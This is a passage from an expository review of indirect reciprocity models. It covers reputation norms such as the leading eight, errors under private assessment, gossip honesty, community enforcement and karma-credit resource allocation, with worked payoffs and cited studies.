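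The definition allows 1,024 combinations of an action rule and an assessment rule. Four action rules treat partners as described when the player's own reputation is good, and they differ in what a player with a bad reputation does. For each action rule, consistency fixes eight of the 16 verdicts. The other eight concern partners who break the rule and can be either good or bad, so each action rule has 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules.

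### Making amends

Peña and colleagues call an action rule "contrite" if people with a bad name cooperate with everyone, including others with a bad name. The action rules of L1 and L2 are contrite. Under the other six norms, two people with bad names refuse to help each other.

Two players with bad names rarely meet, but these meetings determine which norm is stable in every game. In one snowdrift game, mutual cooperation gives each player 9, a lone cooperator gets 6, a lone defector gets 10, and mutual defection gives both players 0. When two discriminators with bad names meet under stern judging, both refuse to help and get 0. This restores their good names, so each earns 9 with the next partner, for a total of 9 over two rounds. A contrite newcomer in the same position cooperates and gets 6, but keeps a bad name because stern judging required a refusal. The next partner therefore refuses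 to help the newcomer, who cooperates again, gets another 6 and only then recovers a good name. The newcomer has earned 12 over the two rounds, so contrite players can invade.

In the reverse case, newcomers who refuse cannot invade a population where everyone is contrite and the norm is consistent. When two contrite people with bad names meet, they cooperate, recover their good names at once, and each earn 9 + 9 = 18 over two rounds. A newcomer who refuses gets 10, keeps the bad name, and gets 6 from the next partner, 16 in total.

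Some of the leading eight norms have a different weakness in stag hunts. L1, L3, L4 and L7 all allow a good person to cooperate with a bad one. In a stag hunt, the good person also gains more by cooperating than by refusing, because a bad partner who is trying to make amends cooperates, and joining in is worth more than exploiting them. People who cooperate with everyone therefore do better than those who follow the norm. L5 and L8 don't have this weakness but can still be invaded in other ways outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. That leaves L2 as the only member of the leading eight that is stable in every dilemma. Under L2, good people refuse to help bad people and lose their good reputation if they don't, while bad people regain a good reputation by cooperating with anyone.

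Under another of the four action rules, people with a bad reputation refuse to help anyone, and a consistent norm restores their good reputation when they do. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures, where people recover their standing by retaliating, though players in the model cannot single out the person who wronged them. Such a norm can survive in snowdrift games and stag hunts, but defectors can invade in the donation game if b is less than 2c, because every second refusal restores their good reputation.

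The new search doesn't weaken the case for the leading eight in the donation game, because all eight are stable in every Prisoner's Dilemma. L2 has an advantage only if people must use one norm for every game. People who could tell the games apart could use L3 in Prisoner's Dilemmas, L1 in snowdrift games and L5 in stag hunts. Each of these norms is stable in its own game, and none is consistent. Peña and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a whole society would have to recognise the game and switch norms together. Their proof that only consistent, contrite norms are stable everywhere also assumes that intended cooperation never fails and that wrong verdicts are vanishingly rare.

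### One bad member in a group

People often deal with several others at once, some with good reputations and some with bad ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this with a three-player public goods game. Each player can put 1 into a common pool, which is multiplied by R and shared equally among all three. With R = 2, a contribution of 1 returns only 2/3 to the contributor, but if all three contribute, each makes a net gain of 1.

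Wei and colleagues found that the most robust norms for three players follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". People contribute when both partners are good, and a good person who faces exactly one bad partner withholds the contribution and keeps a good name. A much more lenient extension of the rule for pairs would have a good person stop contributing only when both partners are bad. The stricter requirements fix five of the 12 verdicts in a three-player assessment rule, and the other seven can go either way, so there are 2⁷ = 128 such norms. With two players, the same principle produces the leading eight.

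Wei and colleagues describe the principle as necessary for cooperation, but their counts show that whether it is necessary depends on how productive the pool is. At R = 2, 528 norms besides the 128 sustain some cooperation. At R = 1.1, where contributing barely benefits the group, only the 128 still do, and at R = 1.02, only 24 of the 128 do.

Strictness harms bystanders more in a group than in a pair. When A refuses B in the donation game, only B goes without. When A withholds 1 from a three-player pool with R = 2, the good member and the bad member each lose 2/3.

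Groups also make recovery harder. In pairs, the share of people with good names settles at the same level wherever it starts, but in groups of three, 12 of the 128 norms have a tipping point. If the share falls below it, for example after a wave of defectors, nearly everyone ends up with a bad name and stays that way. These norms either give people with bad names no way to regain a good one or let them do so only in groups with good members, who are by then too rare to meet. The tipping point exists only if observers wrongly condemn people much more often than they wrongly approve of them.

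### What the judge has to know

An observer using image scoring only has to see whether A helped. Under simple standing or stern judging, the observer must also know B's reputation at the time, and L2 also requires knowing A's own reputation. B's reputation depends on what B did to C and on what people thought of C. Panchanathan and Boyd describe the extra requirement as information about intent, and suggest that it may affect how easily indirect reciprocity could evolve.

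The models keep this manageable by storing each person's past in one public label. A single observer judges each encounter, and the whole population adopts the verdict. Nobody has to trace the chain back beyond B, because B's label already sums it up. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* replaces the single observer with a panel that broadcasts a joint verdict. With a suitable panel size and approval threshold, any of the four rules, even one as crude as image scoring, can support as much cooperation as stern judging.

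Without a shared label, justified defection is hard to recognise. Glynatsi and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether real people excuse it. Even an observer who accepts that a justified refusal should be excused can apply this principle only if they know how B has behaved. Someone who sees A refuse to help B, but hasn't heard what B did to C, will conclude that A turned away a person who deserved help.

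## Is the expectation of future treatment enough to keep selfish players cooperating?

So far, players have followed fixed rules, and the rules that earned more have spread. Suppose instead that A is selfish, thinks ahead and chooses anew at every meeting. A does not want to reward B for past conduct, but will still help if the resulting good reputation is worth more than the 1 that A gives up.

### What a good name is worth

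Glynatsi and colleagues quantify this by comparing two players who differ only in reputation, one good and one bad. Here, everyone is a discriminator and observers use stern judging, so donors earn a good reputation by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. V is the total extra payoff that the player with the good reputation will earn from now on.

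If the two players' next role is recipient, the good one gets b and the bad one gets nothing. Neither name changes, so the good player still has the advantage V to look forward to. If their next role is donor, they face the same choice, give up the same amount and get the same verdict, so the advantage disappears. Each case has a chance of one half, which gives

V = ½(b + V),

and therefore V = b. A good name is worth exactly one gift, or 3 in the running example, because players can expect to be a recipient once before they are next a donor.

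Now let A meet a recipient with a good name, and let observers reach the wrong verdict with probability μ. A gets a good name with probability 1 − μ after helping and μ after refusing. Helping raises the chance by 1 − 2μ, so it pays if

(1 − 2μ)b > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.1, A gains 2.4 in expected future help by giving up 1. Helping stops being worthwhile only when μ, the share of verdicts that observers get wrong, reaches one third. A refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation, because refusing saves 1 and improves A's chance of a good reputation.

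A also gains less because people sometimes fail to help when they mean to, and refusers sometimes pass off a refusal as help. Glynatsi and colleagues show that each of these mistakes multiplies the left side by the chance that it doesn't happen. If all three error rates are 20%, A gains 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.15 and still does slightly better by helping. If they are all 25%, A gains only 0.84 and refuses.

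Simple standing has the same condition, so a greater tolerance of errors cannot explain stern judging's success in simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging succeeds because players who depart from it lose more on average. Staying tolerates errors best of the leading-eight norms. Under staying, a donor's reputation doesn't change when they meet a bad recipient, so a bad reputation lasts longer and a good one is worth more than b.

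A good name can also be worth less than b. Under sixteen other norms, bad donors recover their good name by refusing to help a good recipient. A good player then gives up c as a donor while a bad player gives up nothing, so V falls to b − c. Even if errors are rare, helping is then in a donor's interest only if b exceeds 2c.

### When the future counts for less

Selfish players may care less about later rounds because they are impatient or because the game may end first. Let a payoff in the next round count w times as much as the same payoff now. Under stern judging, a good name at the start of a round is then worth b/(2 − w). Since A benefits from it only from the next round on, helping pays if

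(1 − 2μ) × wb/(2 − w) > c.

If observers make no errors, this is the condition that Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators must meet under full information to earn more than a defector over a lifetime. In the running example, w must exceed 0.5 if observers make no errors and 0.59 if they get a tenth of their verdicts wrong.

The threshold is lower if both players act in every round, because nobody has to wait for a turn as recipient. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that each of the leading eight is then stable under full information if w exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 here. Its simulated agents learn by trial and error which act brings more reward over time. Agents that began by never helping could learn to follow each of the eight norms, so players can respond to future treatment without working out what a reputation is worth.

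Geng and colleagues also report a condition for image scoring, wq > c/b, where q is again the chance of knowing a partner's score. But in this part of their model, agents automatically refused bad recipients and learned only how to treat good ones, so the result does not address Leimar and Hammerstein's objection that image scoring gives a selfish player no reason to refuse anyone.

### The expectation has to be right

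These calculations assume that A is right about how others will behave. If nobody helps anyone, a good reputation brings no benefit, and A does best by always refusing to help. By Glynatsi and colleagues' condition, universal defection is therefore stable under every norm. A society could have the same payoffs, norm and patience as a cooperative one and still not cooperate, because its members correctly expect no help from each other.

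A can have reason to help even while believing that only some donors reward a good name. If a share p of potential donors are discriminators and the rest never help, a good name is worth pb instead of b. With patient players and μ = 0.1, A should help if p exceeds 1/2.4, or about 42%. If A believes that the share is 60% when it is really 20%, A gives up 1 at each meeting with a good recipient and gets back less than half of it on average. Experience should eventually correct this mistake. Underestimating the share is harder to correct if everyone does it, because people who all refuse never find out what would have happened if they had helped.

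Stable norms can also support partial cooperation. Suppose observers give a good name for only half of the acts that stern judging approves of, and for none of the acts it disapproves of. Half the population then has a good name, and half of all recipients get help. A still gains by helping a good recipient, since this raises A's chance of a good name from 0 to ½, which is worth 1.5. Nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior, although everyone would be better off if observers were more attentive.

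Repeated games have many equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour alone. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* concludes from this that repetition makes cooperation feasible in societies of any size, but that we cannot predict from repetition alone whether people will cooperate. The value of a good reputation can explain why cooperation lasts once people expect it, but not where that expectation comes from.

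### Cooperation among people who cannot recognise each other

In the calculations above, everyone knows everyone's reputation. When people other than the victim respond to a wrongdoer, economists call it community enforcement, and they have asked how much people need to know for it to work. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, emphasises that the answer also depends on who meets whom and on which rewards and punishments are feasible.

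The slides for *Lecture 16* (2023) describe an extreme case studied by Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994). An even number of players form random pairs in each round and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players see only what happens in their own encounters and cannot identify their partners. Since nobody can have a reputation, players cannot single out past defectors and refuse to cooperate with them.

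Players can still discourage defection by making it contagious. Everyone helps until someone refuses them, and from then on they refuse everybody. Suppose four people play the game in which both partners act at once and each earns 2 if both help. In the first round A refuses B and earns 3, and from then on both A and B refuse everyone. In the second round there is a one-in-three chance that they meet again and both get nothing. Otherwise, one of them refuses C and the other refuses D, and after that nobody in the group helps anyone.

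B, C and D did nothing to deserve this, but the threat of it can deter A from defecting. By defecting, A earns 3 from B and sooner or later another 3 from C or D, then nothing, whereas A would earn 2 in every round by continuing to help. With these payoffs, A does better by helping if w exceeds 0.54. The threshold is 1/3 for a pair who always meet each other, because the defector's only partner responds at once.

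The people A refused must also be willing to refuse others. In a large group, one of them, B, may reason that almost everyone else is still helping and prefer not to spoil this. Kandori therefore assumed not only that players are patient but also that helping someone who refuses lowers B's payoff enough that B would rather refuse. Ellison showed that cooperation doesn't depend on this second condition. In one version, everyone occasionally sees a random signal and starts helping again. This makes the collapse of cooperation less severe, so B has less reason to avoid spreading it, and the group can recover after a mistake.

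The threat weakens as the group grows, since the refusals take longer to come back to A. Players with so little information cannot sustain cooperation if the population is large relative to their patience (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021, *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*). A few people who never cooperate make it harder still. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that much larger groups with such "bad apples" can sustain cooperation if partners can talk when they meet. Without talk, the number of rounds players can expect to play has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the group's size. With talk, it only has to be large compared with the logarithm. For a group of a million, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14.

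### Records of a partner's own acts

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, studied players who can see what their current partner did in the past, but not what that partner's earlier partners did. Takahashi proved that these players can sustain cooperation even in a very large community if they are patient enough.

The proof uses an equilibrium in which players are always indifferent between helping and refusing. Suppose again that both partners act at once, and let w = 0.9. Everyone always helps partners who helped last time, and helps partners who refused last time with a probability of 63%. If A refuses, A saves 1 now but lowers the chance of getting 3 in the next round by 37 percentage points, which is also worth 1 now. Since A does equally well either way, A has no reason to depart from the equilibrium. This works in the donation game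 if w is at least c/b. If w were lower, the loss from refusing could equal c only if people helped refusers with a probability below zero.

However, indifference is a weak basis for cooperation. A has no reason to refuse exactly 37% of former refusers rather than some other share. Awaya (2014) pointed out in *Community enforcement with observation costs* that A also has no reason to look up a partner's record if it takes any effort. Takahashi's result then fails, however small the effort. Awaya restored cooperation by letting players communicate.

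Players would have a firmer reason to follow the rule if they strictly preferred to help people with good records and refuse people with bad ones. In the donation game, neither image scoring nor a record of A's own acts can create this preference, because a refusal saves A 1 unit of payoff and looks the same on the record whoever the partner is.

In other games, how much A saves depends on what the partner does. When animals mob a predator, joining in is risky, but much less so if others join too. Staying away therefore saves more when the partner also stays away. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, show that simple records can sustain cooperation in such games. They scale the payoffs so that two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. Someone who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. The gain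 from defecting is g against a cooperator and l against a defector.

In their model, a record is just a count of a player's own defections. Mistakes sometimes add to it when the player cooperated. A record is good while the count is below some limit K, and two players cooperate only if both have good records. If K is too low, accidents soon give almost everyone a bad record, but if K is too high, people with clean records can defect safely for years. Some value of K makes the rule strictly best, in the limit of long lives and few mistakes, if

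g < l/(1 + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the right-hand side is 0.71, so up to 71% of players can be cooperators in this limit. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 has g = l = 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.33 and the rule fails. Clark and colleagues criticise earlier research for relying on the donation game, which they consider a special borderline case.

Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin (2018) reached a related result for players with even less information, who see only a small random sample of a partner's past acts. A few members of the population always defect. If everyone else is completely patient, full cooperation is possible when g is smaller than l, but not when g is larger.

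In 2021, Clark and colleagues asked what else a record would have to contain. If it includes only the player's own acts, full cooperation is possible when l exceeds g by enough, or by any amount if g is small. Otherwise no one cooperates, at least in equilibria where players strictly prefer what they do and partners never settle for an outcome that is worse for both. Some of the cooperative equilibria also need "supercooperators", who cooperate even with partners who are about to defect. Without them, too many people would end up with permanently bad records.

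These restrictions disappear if a player's record also shows what the partner did in the same encounter. Observers can then treat A's refusal to help as justified if the partner also refused, and as an offence if the partner helped. Long-lived players can sustain full cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma, provided mistakes are rare. Observers don't need to know the partner's reputation, so they don't have to trace a chain of earlier encounters. Clark and colleagues compare the two kinds of record to online ratings. Users cannot see how a trader's past partners behaved on eBay, but on Airbnb they can look up the feedback those partners received.

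Even when a record makes cooperation possible, players may not cooperate. *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) found, in an experiment with real payments, that showing people their partners' past play may not increase cooperation by itself. Its estimates suggest that some participants always defected, as one would expect if they thought too few others would reward a good record.

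### Karma credits instead of a reputation

Karma credits remove the need to judge a record. Suppose two drivers, each with 9 credits, reach a narrow bridge from opposite sides. One is late for a flight and secretly bids 6, while the other is in no hurry and bids 2. The higher bidder crosses first and pays 6 credits. The other driver receives them under one payment rule, while under another the system's operator shares all payments among the users.

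*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) analyses this as a game in which random pairs from a large population compete repeatedly. Each bid is a whole number from 0 to the player's balance, and a coin toss settles ties. Each player's urgency changes over time, and only that player knows it. Balances are private too, so the drivers at the bridge know nothing about each other's past. A driver's balance still limits how often they can claim to be in a hurry.

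In equilibrium, nobody can do better by bidding differently, and the bids keep the distribution of balances constant. Elokda and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists under mild assumptions. They did not prove that there is only one, or that people would learn to reach it.

The outcome depends on how much people care about the future. People who ignore it bid everything they have. If winners pay losers directly, one person at a time ends up holding all the credits, and coin tosses decide almost every other encounter. People who give the next encounter a weight of 0.98 bid little when they are not in a hurry and save credits for when they are. In the simulations, the more urgent person then nearly always wins. Claiming to be urgent more often doesn't help much. When a tenth of the population was urgent half the time and everyone else a tenth of the time, the frequently urgent group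 won only 44% of its encounters, compared with the 68% it would have won if an all-knowing planner had always chosen the more urgent person.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes users as "playing against their future selves". They yield today to have more credits tomorrow, without having to care about the other person or win anyone's approval. Food banks in the United States already use a similar system, in which they bid "shares" for donated food.

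Credits are also less vulnerable than reputations to pessimism about what others will do. A good reputation brings no benefit if every donor refuses to help people who have one. But if all other drivers bid 0, a driver who bids one credit is certain to win, because the operator enforces the result. The driver only has to trust the operator. This enforcement also limits what karma credits can explain, because the loser of an auction cannot refuse, whereas a driver on an empty road can refuse to help someone with a flat tyre and nobody could enforce a different result.

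### Do people bid as the theory expects?

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested the system on 400 people in the United States, recruited online and split into 20 groups of 20. Everyone started with 9 credits and played 50 rounds against random, anonymous opponents. In each round, participants learned how many points they would earn by winning and had ten seconds to bid credits. The winner earned those points and paid the bid, which the system shared among the group. Participants received a cash bonus based on their points.

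In half of the groups, winning was worth 5 points in half of the rounds and 1 point in the rest. In the other groups, it was worth 9 points in a quarter of the rounds and 1 point in the rest. Players in some groups could bid any whole number up to their balance, while those in others could bid only nothing or half their balance. The table compares the points players earned with what they could have expected if a coin toss had decided every round.

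| High value | Allowed bids | Average gain | Range across five groups | Gain if the more urgent person always won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, half of rounds | Nothing or half | 5.1% | 2.1% to 9.7% | 33% |
| 5 points, half of rounds | Any | 5.4% | 0.8% to 9.1% | 33% |
| 9 points, a quarter of rounds | Nothing or half | 10.7% | 3.3% to 17.3% | 50% |
| 9 points, a quarter of rounds | Any | 8.3% | −0.9% to 13.5% | 50% |

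Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than coin tosses would have, but they achieved only about a sixth to a fifth of the possible gain. In equilibrium, they would have achieved nearly all of it. The coin-toss results are calculations, because no group played without credits.

The benefits were widely shared. When Elokda and colleagues ranked participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth under coin tosses, only the bottom tenth did worse. Most of the 23 people who had stopped playing were in that tenth, and the system had entered bids of 0 for them.

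Participants departed from the equilibrium mainly by bidding too much when winning was worth only 1 point, but this had no clear effect on their results. Bidding too little when winning was worth a lot did hurt them, and most of those who did worse than coin tosses made this mistake. Participants whose bids were, on average, within about one credit of the equilibrium bid gained nearly as much as the theory predicts, and those off by as much as three credits usually still gained something. The worst-performing tenth bid about the same whether winning was worth a little or a lot.

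Impatience alone doesn't explain the overbidding. When winning was worth a lot, the average bids matched those of players who give the next round a weight of 0.8 to 0.98, but when it was worth only 1 point, they matched a weight of about 0.6. The same people seemed to give the future less weight when they should have been saving their credits than when they had an urgent reason to spend them.

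## What happens when people disagree about who is good?

People can easily disagree about whether somebody is a good person. Drivers in a karma system cannot disagree about a balance in this way, because the operator keeps a single one for each driver. The analyses behind the leading eight and the value of a good reputation assumed public assessment, in which all observers share one opinion of each person. Under private assessment, people form their own opinions, which may differ.

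Suppose A, B and C think well of one another and all use stern judging. B helps C, but A mistakes this for a refusal and decides B is bad. When A next meets B, A refuses to help and considers the refusal justified. B and C think B deserved help, so both decide A is bad. C then refuses to help A, and A, who feels innocent, concludes C is bad too.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) uses the first steps of this sequence to show how an error grows. By the end of the sequence, A disagrees with both B and C, although the only error was one mistake by A. Under stern judging, the disagreement is permanent unless somebody makes another mistake, because whenever C helps B, B approves of C, but A considers B bad and condemns C again for helping.

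Simple standing can repair the split because anyone who helps gains a good reputation, whoever they help. When B or C helps the other, A thinks well of the helper again.

### Why stern judging suffers most

Under stern judging, observers who make no mistakes approve of a donor exactly when they agree with the donor about the recipient. If two observers disagree about the recipient, one of them will therefore approve of the donor and the other will not, whatever the donor does. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about somebody, and let x be the chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake when judging a donor. The level of disagreement settles where

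d = d(1 − x) + (1 − d)x,

and the solution is d = 1/2 for any x above zero. Image scoring ruined half of all good names by the same arithmetic under public assessment. Here, even very rare mistakes eventually make two people's opinions of a third as unrelated as two coin tosses. Defectors then have a good name with half the population, like everyone else, and save the cost of helping.

Under simple standing, when two observers disagree about a recipient, they also disagree about the donor only if the donor refuses to help. So as long as most donors help, most disagreements disappear at the next judgment.

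Missing information does less harm if everyone misses the same acts than if people miss different acts and form different opinions as a result. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, use "incomplete observation" to mean that donors' acts sometimes go unseen. Suppose half of all acts go unseen by everyone, and an unseen act leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. With patient players, stern judging and b = 3, a good reputation then lasts longer and is worth 6 instead of 3. Helping improves A's reputation only half as often, so A still gains 3 on average.

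### The leading eight under private assessment

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all eight norms under these conditions. In the simulations, each player keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. The donor and recipient always observe the donor's act, and each of the other players has a 90% chance of observing it. Everyone who observes the act has a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse.

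In the first simulation, 90 players kept fixed strategies: a third followed one of the leading eight norms, a third helped everyone and a third never helped. The table shows how often the norm's followers thought well of each group. In a second simulation, with b = 5 and c = 1, 50 players could switch between the same three strategies and tended to copy those who earned more. The last column gives the norm's average share of that population over the long run.

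| Norm | Followers seen as good | Unconditional helpers seen as good | Defectors seen as good | Norm's long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | 90% | 96% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 95% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 70% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | 50% | 51% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, staying | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% |
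| L8, judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

L3 to L6 all give a good name to a bad person who refuses to help another bad person, so defectors can regain a good name by refusing each other. This happens more often as defectors become more common, and once they have taken over, the norm can hardly ever return. Under L8, by contrast, everyone eventually gets a bad name. Its followers then behave just like defectors, so the two share the population equally.

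Followers of L1 and L7 recognise defectors well, but they think even better of unconditional helpers than of each other, because unconditional helpers never refuse anyone and so are never blamed for a refusal that others consider unjustified. Unconditional helpers can therefore spread, and defectors then exploit them. Only L2 usually beats both unconditional helpers and defectors, but its followers think well of each other little more than half the time. When everyone follows L2, cooperation falls below 70% once the error rate exceeds 5%, even if everyone sees every act.

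In the evolutionary simulations, Hilbe and colleagues found almost no cooperation under five of the eight norms. Under the other three, L1, L2 and L7, cooperation usually stayed below 70% and was highest when the benefit of helping was intermediate. Defectors invade when the benefit is too small, and unconditional helpers invade when it is large.

They also found that if nobody makes another mistake after a single disagreement, everyone always regains a good name under L1, L2, L3 and L5. Under the other four, the population can split permanently into two camps that consider each other bad. Recovery under L2 can take so long that new mistakes happen before it is complete.

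### Can any norm survive private assessment?

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki let all 16 assessment rules that use the donor's act and the recipient's reputation compete directly. In their model, everyone helps only those they consider good, and everyone sees every act but sometimes misjudges it. Only three of the rules can be evolutionarily stable, and stern judging is not one of them. The three are simple standing, shunning, and a rule that condemns everyone and therefore never leads to help.

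Simple standing is stable only if the ratio of b to c falls between two limits. When observers get 10% of their verdicts wrong, it is stable at a ratio of 3, as in the running example, but not at 1.1 or 20. Image scoring can invade below the lower limit, and people who think well of everyone can invade above the upper one. The range widens as observers make fewer errors.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether a norm can last once nearly everyone follows it. In the simulations, the norm also had to come back after defectors had won, which may be why simple standing almost vanishes in the table. Hilbe and colleagues did find a small range of conditions under which simple standing resists both defectors and unconditional helpers. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, found many evolutionarily stable rules under private assessment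 without errors, but none with errors. Whether any norm is stable may therefore depend on how a model represents judgments and mistakes.

### More than two grades of reputation

An observer who can only label people good or bad may condemn a lifelong helper after one mistaken observation. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces these labels with private scores from −5 to +5. Observers raise a donor's score by one for an act that is good under the norm and lower it by one for an act that is bad. They treat anyone with a score of at least 0 as good.

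Suppose a donor always helps people whom the observer considers good, but the observer misreads 5% of these acts. With two labels, the observer thinks the donor is bad 5% of the time. With eleven scores, the donor usually has a score at or near +5, and the observer considers a donor at +5 bad only after giving six more bad marks than good ones. In the long run, the observer thinks the donor is bad after only about one in 47 million observations.

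With these scores, Schmid and colleagues found cooperation rates of almost 90% under L1, L2 and L7 in the same kind of evolutionary competition. The rates stayed above 80% even when observers misread a tenth of all acts. L8 also sustained cooperation, but at a lower rate. L3 to L6 still lost to defectors, who could keep restoring their reputations by refusing to help each other. Schmid and colleagues therefore add to the four principles of the leading eight a requirement that a bad person must not earn approval by refusing to help another bad person.

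Cooperation was highest with an intermediate number of grades. On a long scale, someone who has reached +5 can refuse six deserving people before observers stop helping, so observers are slow to catch a helper who turns defector. Even going from two grades to three cut L2's long-run share from 89% to 46%. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* reports a similar trade-off in a model where reputations and donations can take any value. If reputations respond less to what people do, the benefit of helping has to be larger to keep cooperation stable.

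Observers who prefer two labels can get some of this protection by checking two of a person's acts and condemning the person only if both look bad. If they misread 5% of acts, they condemn a reliable helper only when they misread both, or once in 400 times. But a defector passes if they misread either act, which happens almost 10% of the time, compared with 5% when they check only one.

Being more forgiving doesn't work as well. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) tested two kinds of generosity with the leading eight norms. In the first, players occasionally judged people to be good who were bad under their norm. This lowered cooperation because each private act of forgiveness created a new disagreement. In the second, players occasionally helped people they should have refused under their norm. This sometimes raised cooperation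 slightly because everyone could see the help, but the norms still failed to spread.

### Talking until people agree

People can also reduce disagreement by sharing their opinions. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) models gossip as a repeated process in which a randomly chosen person adopts another person's opinions. Assessment is private without gossip and becomes public if gossip continues endlessly.

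A little gossip doesn't reduce disagreement much. A group of 50 has 1,225 pairs of people, and when one person adopts another's opinions, only those two are certain to agree afterward. To halve the disagreement, each person must adopt someone else's opinions about 17 times on average, or about 34 times in a group of 100.

The shared opinion doesn't have to be correct. If everyone in the three-person example had shared A's mistaken view of B, B would have lost some help unfairly, but nobody would have condemned A for refusing B. The panel of judges in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* produces the same agreement with a single announcement, provided people accept its verdict over their own impressions.

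### Why should gossip be honest?

Most models assume that people report truthfully. In *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022), players also choose what to report. Players in random pairs decide at the same time whether to help each other, then each tags the other as good or bad, and the tagged player's next partner sees the tag. One possible population consists entirely of honest discriminators who use stern judging.

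Honesty is unstable in this basic version because players' payoffs depend on their own acts and the tags they receive, but not on the tags they give. A careless player who tags every partner as good earns exactly as much as an honest player, so careless players can become common by chance, and defectors then keep their good tags. If nobody makes mistakes, it is also impossible to tell honest and careless players apart, because everybody helps and deserves a good tag.

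Odouard and Price stabilise honesty by having people judge what others say. In each round, some players observe instead of playing. Each observer watches one other person, who may also be an observer, and checks the tag that person gives. The observer tags the person as good if the observer agrees with that tag, and as bad if the observer disagrees or the person withheld a tag. Liars therefore lose help, just as people who refuse to help do. Occasional mistakes are also necessary because they produce refusals and bad tags for people to judge, which exposes dishonest players.

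Some players must be observers, but not too many, because a player's tag for what they said replaces the tag for what they did. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, a tenth of players are observers, and a tenth of bad acts or false tags fail to bring the proper response. Honest discriminators then do strictly better than anyone else if the next round counts at least 0.49 times as much as the present one. If more than 44% of players are observers, even perfectly patient players have reason to stop helping.

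A false tag brings the liar no benefit in this model, so a small penalty is enough to deter lying. With the numbers above and a weight of 0.9 on the next round, a lie lowers the liar's expected payoff by about 0.21. That penalty would not deter someone who gained more than 0.21 by ruining a rival. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, note that people use false gossip to damage others. They also cite evidence that listeners protect themselves by trusting stories more when they come from several independent sources and by considering the gossiper's relationship to the target.

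### A learner that chooses its words

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, studied whether a selfish computer program could learn both how much to give and how to rate donors. A rating affects the program's own payoff only indirectly, by changing how others treat the donor, whose later behaviour may eventually affect the program. Standard learning methods failed to capture this indirect effect and settled on the same response to everyone. Lin and colleagues instead had the program estimate from public behaviour how each of the others responds to reputations, then calculate how a small change in its own gifts or ratings would affect its later payoff.

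In the main test, the other players either never gave or gave more when both they and the recipient had good reputations. The learner came to vary its gifts with the recipient's reputation and its ratings with the situation, and it earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. When each pair met only once in each direction, its payoff fell to 79%. It was still selective about whom it helped, but it gave everyone the same rating.

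This fits Odouard and Price's argument that people have little reason to choose their words carefully if the consequences don't affect them. However, only one player was learning, and some of the others gave more after receiving praise, so the setup itself rewarded useful ratings. The experiment does not show that a whole population of learners would become honest.

### When to rely on one's own experience

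If other people's reports are unreliable, A could ignore them and consider only how B has treated A. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) compares the two policies in one model. Players never misread their own encounters, but they misread other people's encounters with probability ε. They always help partners they consider good, and they sometimes forgive a refusal.

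As before, direct reciprocity requires the chance that two players meet again to be at least c/b. In a population of n players who consider everyone's encounters, the chance only has to be at least

c / (b + (n − 2)[(1 − 2ε)b − c]).

Indirect reciprocity requires a lower chance of meeting again than direct reciprocity, which requires c/b, as long as ε is below (1 − c/b)/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, people should rely on their own experience if they misread more than a third of what happens between others. In a large group, the change is abrupt. With 50 players, indirect reciprocity requires a 1.4% chance of meeting again when ε is 10% and 8% when ε is 30%, compared with 33% for direct reciprocity. When ε reaches 34%, the required chance jumps to 93%, and at 35% no chance is high enough. Combining personal experience with information about others never sustains cooperation where neither could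 alone.

These limits depend on the assumption that people never misread their own encounters. Schmid and colleagues found that if people misread their own encounters as often as they misread other people's, indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation wherever direct reciprocity can.

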